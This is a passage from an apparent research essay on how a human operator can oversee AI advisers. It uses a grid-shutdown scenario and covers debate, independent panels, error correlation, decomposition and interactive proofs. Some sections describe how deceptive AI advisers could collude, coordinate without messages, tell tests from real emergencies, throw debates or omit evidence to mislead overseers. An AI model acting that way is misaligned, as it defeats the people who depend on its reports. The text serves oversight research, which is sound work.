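The four sets of results fit a pattern that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone report in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Teams lost accuracy on decisions but gained when creating content. The average loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it may not describe newer systems.

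Participants in Bowman's study, working alone, did as well on the exam questions as the model did when researchers asked it directly for an answer. Participants working with the model did better than either. The gain in DeepMind's study came from sentences on which people did better than the fact-checker. In Recchia's first study, people began 20 points behind the model and were still behind it at the end.

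### Why deferring becomes harder to beat

When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overruling an adviser does more good than harm only if more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. In Recchia's first study, each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and they gave the right answer on 72 of these. Given their overall accuracy of 71 per cent, they must also have rejected about 103 of the 576 answers that the model had right, so only 41 per cent of their rejections were correct.

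A more accurate adviser would have made people's rejections less useful. Suppose people still rejected 37.5 per cent of wrong answers and 18 per cent of right ones, but the adviser was right 95 per cent of the time. Only one rejection in ten would then be correct, or one in 50 if the adviser was right 99 per cent of the time. In practice, people might reject a better adviser's answers less often, but then they would probably also miss a larger share of its mistakes.

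Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The DeepMind study is a partial exception. People given evidence did better than people who saw a verdict and a confidence score, but only on sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, and only until people had more practice.

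### When the rare mistake is the costly one

Lower average accuracy can be worth accepting if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than refusing a right one. In the first study, someone who always deferred would have accepted all 192 wrong answers. The participants accepted only 120 of them but rejected about 103 right ones. They therefore did less harm than deferring would have if accepting a wrong answer was more than 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If it was more than 3.9 times as bad, refusing every answer without any discussion would have done even less harm.

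The table shows how this range changes with a better adviser if people keep accepting and rejecting answers at the same rates. Each figure is the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the harm of rejecting a right one.

| Adviser is right | People's judgment beats always accepting above | Always refusing beats people's judgment above |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 12 |
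| 95% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 47 | 130 |

With an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time, people's judgment is useful only if a wrong acceptance is between 9 and 25 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For the earlier protocol with 84 per cent accuracy, the range was much wider, from 3.6 to 100. The range is narrow here because people accepted 82 per cent of right answers but also 62.5 per cent of wrong ones, so their acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. If the operator judged as they did, accepting the recommendation would raise her odds that it was right from 19 to 1 to about 25 to 1, and refusing it would lower them to about 9 to 1.

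The grid case probably falls below this range too, so an operator who starts out 95 per cent confident in the system should follow its recommendation even if a discussion like those in the study leaves her doubtful. A recommendation to launch a nuclear strike would be far above the range, and a decision maker whose judgment was no better than the participants' should refuse it however persuasive the discussion was. Between these extremes, a decision maker would need to know fairly precisely how the two harms compare.

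Reading arguments for both answers would probably widen the range, because it helped people when the model was wrong and did not clearly hurt them when the model was right. It is therefore a reasonable choice when accepting a wrong answer is the greater danger, though the evidence comes from a single unplanned comparison.

Participants caught the model's mistakes less often than the 72 successes suggest. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer during the discussion, so the participant had only to agree. Another 12 involved apparent slips in recording the answer, outside help, prior knowledge, or no useful information. Questioning led the participant to the right answer in only the remaining 40, about one in five of the model's 192 wrong answers. This usually happened because the model contradicted itself. An adviser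 that was competently deceptive or consistently mistaken would not contradict itself.

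## Independent advisers who may disagree

The grid operator could also ask AI systems from several developers whether to black out the region, without showing any of them the monitoring system's recommendation or the others' answers.

In most debate experiments, the researchers assign the two sides, so the debaters disagree whatever the truth is, and the judge can learn only from their arguments. If advisers reach their own answers, the operator also learns from whether they agree. If four systems that were free to give any answer all report an attack, that is some evidence of an attack even before she reads their reasoning.

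However, independent advisers don't have to answer each other's objections, so a false claim may go unchallenged. The operator can get some of the benefits of both independence and debate by collecting every adviser's written answer before letting those who disagree argue. This order is necessary because an adviser that has read another's answer is no longer independent of it.

### Sincere and assigned arguments

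Some evidence suggests that models argue more persuasively for answers they would have given anyway. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models 300 moral and contentious questions, each worded in several ways. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then argued for and against those answers before a weaker model. All four were more persuasive when defending their own answers, both in debates and as lone consultants.

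An adviser that misreported its own analysis might therefore be at a disadvantage, but the operator couldn't rely on the quality of its arguments to spot it. When another model compared pairs of arguments without knowing which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The study's questions had no correct answers, so it doesn't show that sincere advice makes judges more accurate.

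The study also suggests how the operator should ask for advice. When the researchers described a judge who probably disagreed with the models, the models often chose to defend the judge's side. They rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge, so the operator should not tell her advisers that she suspects a faulty sensor. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, so the operator should have all her advisers answer at the same time.

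### Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates

Political leaders faced a similar problem long before AI. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that a president should hear committed advocates of several options before choosing. He thought this worked only if the advocates had comparable information and influence, someone at the top supervised the process, and there was enough time for a real exchange. In one of the failures he described, a president is impressed by his advisers' consensus but never finds out how they reached it.

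The operator could meet the first condition better than most presidents, because she can give every AI system the same data and computing time. But two hours leave little time for an exchange, and nobody else is available to supervise it.

If nobody disagrees, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to attack the proposed plan. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone, but found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that people who sincerely disagreed with a group prompted more original ideas than people who were only playing devil's advocate. These were laboratory exercises, and original ideas do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

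The operator could use both sincere and assigned dissent. She would first collect the advisers' sincere answers, because an appointed critic objects whether or not anything is wrong. If all the advisers agreed, she could then tell one of them to make the best case against their answer.

### The economics of competing experts

Economists have studied when a decision maker can learn the truth from advisers who want to influence her. Suppose the case for a shutdown depends on how many of four control devices the intruders have altered. Each device has a log that nobody can forge, and an adviser can show each log to the operator or withhold it.

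An adviser that wants a shutdown shows the decision maker two logs from altered devices. If she knows that there are four logs and which result the adviser wants, she should conclude that the other two devices are clean, because the adviser would otherwise have shown her those logs too, so the adviser gains nothing by withholding them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisers.

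If the operator doesn't know about the other two logs, she may think that the intruders altered everything they needed. A second adviser that wanted to keep the power on would show her the clean logs. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the result, the advisers reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. But if both developers feared blame for a missed attack, both advisers might favour a shutdown and neither would mention the clean devices. Competition alone is therefore not generally enough for a poorly informed decision maker, though sufficiently opposed interests can make up for her ignorance.

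Now suppose there are no logs, and the advisers can only state how many devices the intruders altered. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision maker who consults two such experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If the experts can also reply to each other, she may learn the whole truth. The model assumes that both experts know the truth, so the second has no honest mistakes to correct. AI systems do make such mistakes, so a second system could help the operator by correcting the first, even if both had the same bias.

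Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) considers evidence that someone has to search for. Suppose the operator can reward an adviser only according to what she decides. If one adviser searches for evidence on both sides and finds it, the two findings may cancel out and leave her decision unchanged. The adviser would then earn no more than if it had found nothing, so it has little reason to do both searches. Two advocates, each rewarded if the decision goes its way, would both have a reason to search. But each would also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts its own side.

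AI advisers fit these models only partly. A model trained to win debates has learned from rewards much like an advocate's, but an ordinary assistant gets no reward that depends on the operator's decision. The operator can tell one system to look for signs of an attack and another to look for innocent explanations, and give each plenty of computing time. She can also have unforgeable evidence if the company keeps copies of its logs where intruders cannot reach them. She will find it much harder to know which way each adviser is biased. Telling two systems to argue opposite sides does not give them opposite aims, and training could have given both the same unwanted aim.

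Adding advisers can do harm when their biases are hidden. Thordal-Le Quement analyses a decision maker who pays to consult experts one after another, without knowing which are biased. A biased expert may imitate an unbiased one so that the decision maker stops consulting others. She can then end up worse off when more experts are available or when they are more trustworthy. The problem arises when she cannot commit in advance to how many she will consult. The operator could avoid much of it by fixing the number of advisers beforehand and asking them all at once.

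*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It shows that a person who consults several AI systems with differently flawed aims can, under some conditions, do as well as with one perfectly aligned system. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the systems' aims comes close to the person's own. For example, one system might give too much weight to avoiding blackouts and another too much to protecting equipment, while the operator's priorities lie in between. But if every system aimed to conceal a fault in AI-controlled equipment, no mixture of their aims would match the operator's.

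This theory also relies on competition for users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) presents a related model in which AI providers first commit to how their systems will converse, and users then choose among them. Users can try several systems and learn which ones help with the questions they care about. The operator could do this for routine alarms, but she has never been able to compare the systems' advice on an emergency shutdown.

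### How people use a second opinion

Even a good second opinion helps only if the person uses it well. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of an AI model that classified 15 of the 20 correctly. Three of the four groups also saw another person's verdict on each review, without reasons.

The second opinions made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, but also more likely to reject its right answers, by 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations. Both effects are small. The second is smaller, but it applied to more answers because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

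Participants seem to have reacted more to disagreement itself than to whether it was justified. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant with no second opinion accepted about 87 per cent of the AI's right answers and 79 per cent of its wrong ones. When a peer who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, these figures fell to about 67 and 55 per cent, so acceptance of right answers fell nearly as much as acceptance of wrong ones.

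The least reliable peers had the largest effect. One group saw verdicts from people who agreed with the AI on only 30 per cent of the reviews. Since the AI was wrong on 25 per cent, those people could have been right on at most 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. The operator should find out how reliable a second adviser is before she rejects a recommendation on its advice.

In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, which made no detectable difference. In two of the four conditions, accuracy was significantly lower than without a second opinion, and in the other two it was no better.

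The third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion. Having the option still made people reject more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Results were better among people who requested at least one second opinion and whose peers usually agreed with the AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers than similar people without second opinions, and did not clearly reject more right ones. This is weaker evidence, because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

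The participants saw only verdicts, spent about three minutes on the whole task, and earned five cents for each correct answer. The operator would also see the advisers' reasons and have much more to lose, so she might weigh the disagreement better. But her first adviser is also better, so there are more correct recommendations that a mistaken second opinion could lead her to reject.

### Advisers that are wrong together

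Agreement among advisers is worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, which is no better than having a single safeguard.

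Most groups of advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. Their error correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. *K* advisers with an average correlation of *ρ* give as much information as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent advisers. Five advisers with a *ρ* of 0.7 count as about 1.3. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot rise above 1/*ρ*, so even 100 such advisers would count as only 1.4.

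The effective number measures how much the average vote varies by chance. It doesn't directly measure how far the operator should trust a vote, so the table uses the beta-binomial model, in which some cases are harder than others for all the advisers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the beta-binomial predicted the accuracy of panels of repeated runs of one AI model, typically to within a percentage point. Treating the runs as independent typically gave errors of eight or nine points.

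The table covers five advisers, assuming that each is right 84 per cent of the time and that their errors are unrelated to the monitoring system's. The last three columns show how many times the vote multiplies the odds that the majority's answer is right.

| Error correlation | Effective number of advisers | Vote of 5 to 0 | Vote of 4 to 1 | Vote of 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | about 4,000 | 145 | 5.3 |
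| 0.2 | 2.8 | 79 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 23 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Suppose the operator's odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the recommendation and all five advisers reject it. If the advisers' errors were independent, the odds would become about 200 to 1 against it. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the odds would still be about 2 to 1 in favour.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic if all five advisers are the same system. Yang and colleagues measured correlations between 0.66 and 0.71 when they ran models from the Chinese developer MiniMax repeatedly on the same questions. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97, so five runs gave barely more information than one.

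Different models are less alike, but still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

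More capable models may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

These figures imply that if one of the three models is wrong, another has roughly a 60 per cent chance of being wrong too. Suppose the monitoring system and a second adviser shared errors at this rate, and each was right 92 per cent of the time. If the two agreed, the odds that they were right would rise from 11.5 to 1 to about 19 to 1. If their errors were independent, the odds would rise to 132 to 1.

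If the two advisers disagreed, the operator's odds would fall to even however correlated their errors were, because two equally accurate advisers are equally likely to be the one that is wrong. So although high correlation takes away most of the value of agreement and makes disagreement rarer, a disagreement is just as informative when it happens.

The models in these experiments judged short answers and sentences rather than advising anyone. Systems analysing weeks of network traffic might share fewer errors, because they could go wrong in more ways, or they might share more, because they would all read the same misleading data. Still, the results give the operator a reason not to assume that systems are independent just because they have different names.

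### What makes advisers more independent

Using models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors in these studies. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Kohli found that models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

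Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent but only slightly more accurate. The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3 per cent. The operator needs advisers that are accurate as well as different, since even a coin toss is independent of every adviser but is worthless as advice.

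Other studies also found little benefit from combining models. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that majority votes among three small models improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel clearly beat its best member. On 83 questions where Jev, a judging model, was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times.

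Giving the advisers different evidence may help the operator more. One system could read the network traffic, another the electrical measurements from the substations, and a third the maintenance records. If the first reported an attack because of a faulty sensor, the second system's measurements might show that the current was normal. The experiments did not test this, since every model saw the same material. But using different evidence addresses the risk that intruders could mislead every adviser by altering one shared source, which no choice of models can remove.

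The drawback is that each adviser knows less. A real attack might be obvious in the network traffic but not yet show in the electrical measurements, and an adviser that sees only those measurements would then be wrong to report that all was well. The operator should ask each adviser what it would expect to see in its data if there were an attack, so that she can tell evidence against an attack from a lack of evidence.

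Human advisers may be another source of independence. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. This estimate is probably too high, because the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A retired engineer who has never used the monitoring system might be less accurate than the AI advisers, but she is unlikely to share all their blind spots.

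### Collusion between advisers

Error correlations measured on ordinary questions describe unintentional mistakes. Several systems could make different mistakes in every test and still coordinate on a false answer in a high-stakes decision, so a low correlation in past cases does not rule out coordination.

Advisers could do this by exchanging messages, for example through a shared log or a document that all of them can edit. The operator's company can make this harder by running the advisers on separate machines and giving each a read-only copy of the data. It should set this up long before an emergency, because two hours is not enough time to find every channel between the advisers.

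Preventing advisers from communicating doesn't stop them from coordinating. Copies of one model with the same hidden aim could each work out that a false report would succeed only if the others made it too, and each could expect the others to reason the same way. Systems from different developers would find this harder because they would have to predict how a different model reasons, so using them may protect better against collusion than against honest mistakes.

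If the advisers cannot communicate with each other, the operator could check whether they are colluding on a false conclusion by asking each one separately which device the intruders altered first, when, and through which account. Honest advisers reading the same records should give similar answers, whereas colluding ones would have to invent the same details independently. This check fails if the intruders planted a false story in the records, because every adviser would then find the same false details.

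A company could also test its advisers by mixing realistic test alarms, whose true causes it knows, with real ones. An adviser that could not tell the tests from real emergencies would risk being caught whenever it lied. But an emergency shutdown is so unusual that an adviser might well recognise the real one.

Debate instead discourages collusion during training by rewarding one debater for exposing the other. But a system could still lose on purpose if its goal of causing a blackout outweighed its goal of winning.

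### When the advisers split

If some advisers recommend the shutdown and others oppose it, the operator should not simply count votes. With a correlation of 0.7, a vote of four to one shifts her odds by a factor of only 1.6, because a split suggests that these advisers find the case hard. Three similar AI systems that read the same traffic may together deserve no more weight than one adviser of comparable accuracy that used different evidence.

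She should first find out what the disagreement is about. Each adviser could name, in writing, the fact that would most change its answer. If they disagree about a sensor's power supply, as in the earlier debate, she can send someone to look at the wiring. The disagreement is useful because it helps her spend the little time she has on a question that matters. If the advisers had all agreed, she would have had no such lead, even if they were all wrong.

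The advisers can then read one another's answers and respond. An adviser that changes its answer should say which new fact persuaded it. The change is informative if the adviser cites a record it had missed. If it only notes that most of the others disagree, the operator has learned nothing new and lost an independent opinion. She should therefore keep the original answers and treat later agreement as weaker evidence than agreement among those originals.

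Another adviser can break a tie, but its answer probably adds little information if it resembles the advisers she has already asked. She would do better to choose one that is known to be reliable on similar alarms and can see evidence the others lacked. She should also decide in advance how much weight to give its answer, or she may be tempted to keep asking advisers until one agrees with what she already wanted to do.

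If she still cannot resolve the disagreement when time runs out, the decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If both advisers seem equally likely to be right, she should risk the less harmful mistake, which here probably means cutting the power. It is best to agree on this rule beforehand, since people under pressure may otherwise follow whichever adviser sounds more certain.

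## Decomposition and judging a recommendation piece by piece

When advisers disagree, the operator can look for the fact they disagree about. She can also look for such facts in a single recommendation by splitting it into claims that people can judge separately.

### From one large question to many small ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes decomposition as a way to train AI systems on tasks too large for one person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. In its method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, several copies of the current AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

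For instance, the person might compare two designs for a city's transit system by asking which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. The questions form a tree, with the easiest at the ends of its branches.

A poor split can still be useful in training. Christiano and colleagues note that the copies only need to do slightly better together than one does alone, because the system can learn from even a small improvement. The operator has only one round, so her split has to work the first time. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues don't show that it would. In them, a program split five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and they say the results don't show whether people can split real tasks.

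Ought, a non-profit research group, studied decomposition under the name factored cognition. In a 2018 talk, it described a tree of questions, each given to a different person. Each person has perhaps 15 minutes and sees only her own question and the answers to any smaller questions she asks. Ought expected difficulty with problems that people normally solve by learning new concepts over a long time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Recognising an intrusion in network traffic may be a problem of this kind, since it can depend on years of experience.

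### Five claims about the shutdown

The monitoring system's recommendation is right if five claims are true: malicious code is present in the control network, it will run tonight, it can destroy the transformers, a shutdown would prevent this, and nothing milder would.

Suppose the operator gives each of the five claims to a different colleague, each colleague is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If she accepts the recommendation only when every claim passes, she will reject 23 per cent of correct recommendations. But she will accept only 4 per cent of those with a single false claim, because the colleague checking that claim has to be wrong while the other four are right.

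This rule suits a decision maker who mainly fears acting on bad advice, but for the grid operator, refusing good advice is the greater danger. If her odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of the recommendation, they are still about 4.5 to 1 after at least one claim fails.

She would do better to ask her colleagues for probabilities. If a missed attack were ten times as bad as a needless blackout, she should cut the power whenever the recommendation has more than a 9 per cent chance of being right. A recommendation that depends on five claims would reach that level even if each claim were only 62 per cent likely to be true, given that the ones before it were true. If she refused to act whenever one claim looked doubtful, she could fail to order a shutdown that she ought to order.

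If the colleagues' errors tend to happen together, all five verdicts are right more often, up to 95 per cent of the time, but the errors are harder to correct. With independent errors, she could put each claim to three colleagues and take the majority view, which would raise the chance that all five verdicts are right from 77 to 96 per cent. If everyone relied on the same altered log, the extra colleagues would not help, and a false story could pass all five checks.

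One claim may also account for most of the doubt. If colleagues judge four claims correctly 99 per cent of the time and the fifth only 80 per cent, all five verdicts are again right about 77 per cent of the time. Improving accuracy on the fifth claim to 95 per cent would raise that figure to 91 per cent, whereas perfect accuracy on one of the other four would raise it only to 78 per cent.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check if each is much easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking a long matrix multiplication. Under the difficulty they assume, five quick randomised tests would accept at most 3.3 per cent of wrong results, while redoing the whole calculation could accept up to 6.2 per cent. The advantage disappears if redoing it is half as difficult as they assume. Each quick test also covers the entire calculation, so a wrong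 result is accepted only if it passes all five, whereas only one colleague checks each claim in the operator's split.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, William Saunders and others at Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a whole argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. In both cases, the expert then argued for the claim, using smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge rated how likely one step's conclusion was, given the evidence shown. An argument passed only if every step passed.

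Several judges rated each step of the arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps per argument. The settings that worked best took roughly the lowest rating that any judge gave a step and required it to be above 23 per cent. With these settings, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. With a different rule for combining the ratings and a pass mark of 50 per cent, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, which is little better than guessing.

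The verdict depended so much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought chose the best settings after seeing the results, but the operator would have to choose hers in advance. It is also unclear whether splitting the argument helped. Judges who saw the main claim with quotations, without the smaller claims in between, were 65 per cent accurate under their own best settings, compared with 69 per cent for the longer arguments. Ought says its data don't establish a difference.

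In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the 50 per cent mark, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But nothing in the argument showed that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement, and the real reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation could not show that something was absent.

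Many of the wrongly rejected claims had real evidence behind them, but it was spread so thinly through the review that no short quotation conveyed it. A monitoring system that had recognised an attack from thousands of faint signs could have its warning rejected for the same reason.

These were exploratory results from one-page reviews, and Ought's own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments. They are better evidence about how step-by-step judging fails than about how often it would fail in a control room.

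### Splits that help people find mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues obtained much larger gains in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024). They asked 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. A model had reorganised some of the programs into smaller pieces, each with a stated purpose. It had learned to do this from examples of which splits had helped people in practice.

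Non-experts fully repaired 30 per cent of the original programs and 63.3 per cent of the reorganised ones, slightly more than the 56.7 per cent of originals that experts repaired. Experts repaired 90 per cent of the reorganised programs. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach the same average test score. Reorganising the programs helped very little on easy problems.

However, the programmers' task differed from the operator's. Wen and colleagues had removed every program that already worked, so participants knew that each remaining program contained a mistake and never had to decide whether to accept it. The researchers also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

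The operator shouldn't rely on how clear a split looks when choosing one. When people compared two splits without using them, they picked the more helpful one 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, when given examples, picked it 78.1 per cent of the time.

More recent human studies are less encouraging, though none repeats this test. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the freelancers gained nothing from GPT-4's list of questions to research. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting the work of an AI agent that browses the web to answer questions. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few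 to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence suggests that an operator with five neat claims on her screen could also miss an error and feel more confident in her judgment.

Studies of automated fact-checkers provide more evidence, but it is less direct and it conflicts. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting claims improved accuracy on all five of its tests, by 0.2 to 25.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on complex scientific claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that splitting every claim by a fixed template of who, what, when, where, why and how scored up to 27.6 points lower than judging the claim whole, while splitting claims into individual facts scored at most 7.4 points lower. The method of splitting seems to matter at least as much as the decision to split.

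### Mistakes in the split itself

The main objection to decomposition is that every piece can be true and the recommendation still wrong. None of the five claims concerns the harm the shutdown itself might do. If the intruders had also disabled the equipment that restarts the grid, a blackout planned for one night could last for weeks, and five correct verdicts would still lead the operator to order the shutdown.

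A word can also change its meaning between claims. The malicious code might be present on the company's office computers, and code of that type might be able to destroy transformers if it ran on the control devices. Each colleague would be right to approve his claim, but only someone who saw both claims would notice that they concerned different machines.

Omissions are hard to see because the adviser's account covers only what it did. In one task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to collect every appetizer with tuna from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the relevant recipes. The researchers suggest that people need to see which sources an agent left unread and what it searched for without finding. The operator should ask the monitoring system for both. An adviser trying to deceive her would leave them out, and could mislead her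 about something that none of its claims covered.

Wen and colleagues could check automatically that a reorganised program gave the same outputs as the original on test cases, but no such test can show that five claims together justify a blackout.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that a second party can challenge how the recommendation was split into claims. The operator could show the whole recommendation to a challenger and ask it to name a missing claim, or a term whose meaning changes between claims. The challenger would need to answer in its own words, which Ought's experiment did not allow in rebuttals. Ought proposed lifting that restriction but had not tested whether this would help. The reply is convincing for omissions that an outsider would think of, such as whether the grid can restart, but less so if the challenger overlooks the same things as the monitoring system.

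The challenger also needs limits, because it could defeat any recommendation by adding claims. With ten claims instead of five, each judged correctly 95 per cent of the time, a correct recommendation would have all its claims accepted only 60 per cent of the time. Fact-checkers face a similar problem. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight fall in performance to the rule that every part of a claim must have support, since minor parts can be hard to verify. For each claim it adds, the challenger should therefore say what the operator ought to do differently if the claim were false. If nothing should change, she can leave the claim out.

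The grid company could do much of this work before any emergency. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser lists the requirements before the AI system starts to answer questions, so its answers cannot change the list. The company could likewise write down what must be true of any recommended shutdown, including that the grid can restart. The challenger would then only have to look for what was unusual about the shutdown being recommended.

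### Choosing what to check next

A split can help the operator even if she never combines the verdicts, because each false claim would point her to a different action.

| Claim | Possible check before the deadline | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code is present | Compare the software on one device with a trusted copy | Leave the power on and look for a faulty sensor |
| It will run tonight | Find what triggers it | Leave the power on while crews remove it |
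| It can destroy transformers | Ask whether separate safety switches would act first | Leave the power on and prepare for lesser damage |
| A shutdown prevents this | Ask whether the code could still act during the restart | Protect the transformers some other way |
| Nothing milder would | Ask how soon crews could run the substations by hand | Take the milder step |

A doubtful claim is worth checking only if someone can learn more about it before the deadline. If nobody can discover the trigger by then, more work on the second claim would waste time. The last claim is often a better one to check, since her own crews may be a better source on running substations by hand than the monitoring system is.

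The check should also give a different result if the claim is false. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed hidden defects but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a fault. The operator would learn more by comparing a control device's software with a trusted copy than by confirming that the device responds normally.

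Suppose the five colleagues have reported and only one has rejected the claim he checked. If a wrong recommendation contains one false claim, equally likely to be any of the five, the operator's odds in favour of the recommendation fall from 19 to 1 to about 5 to 1. She then asks another colleague, equally reliable and independent, to check the rejected claim. If he accepts it, her odds rise to about 78 to 1. If he rejects it too, they become nearly 4 to 1 against. If she had asked him to recheck a claim that had already passed, his answer would hardly have changed her odds.

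## Prover-verifier schemes and answers built to be checked

In a prover-verifier scheme, the adviser is the prover and the weaker checker is the verifier. The scheme relies on checks that a false claim would probably fail.

### Interactive proofs

Prover-verifier schemes come from computer science, where Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced interactive proofs in 1985, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is an ordinary program that can ask questions and make random choices before it accepts or rejects the claim. A proof system needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

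For example, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Ten right answers in a row give her strong evidence of a difference she cannot see, although she still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

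A weak verifier can check a great deal by asking questions and making random choices. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the large class that debate can also settle. Debate resembles an interactive proof with two competing provers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposes using a single prover instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach, like debate, treats the human's judgments as correct by definition.

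### Training a model to write checkable answers

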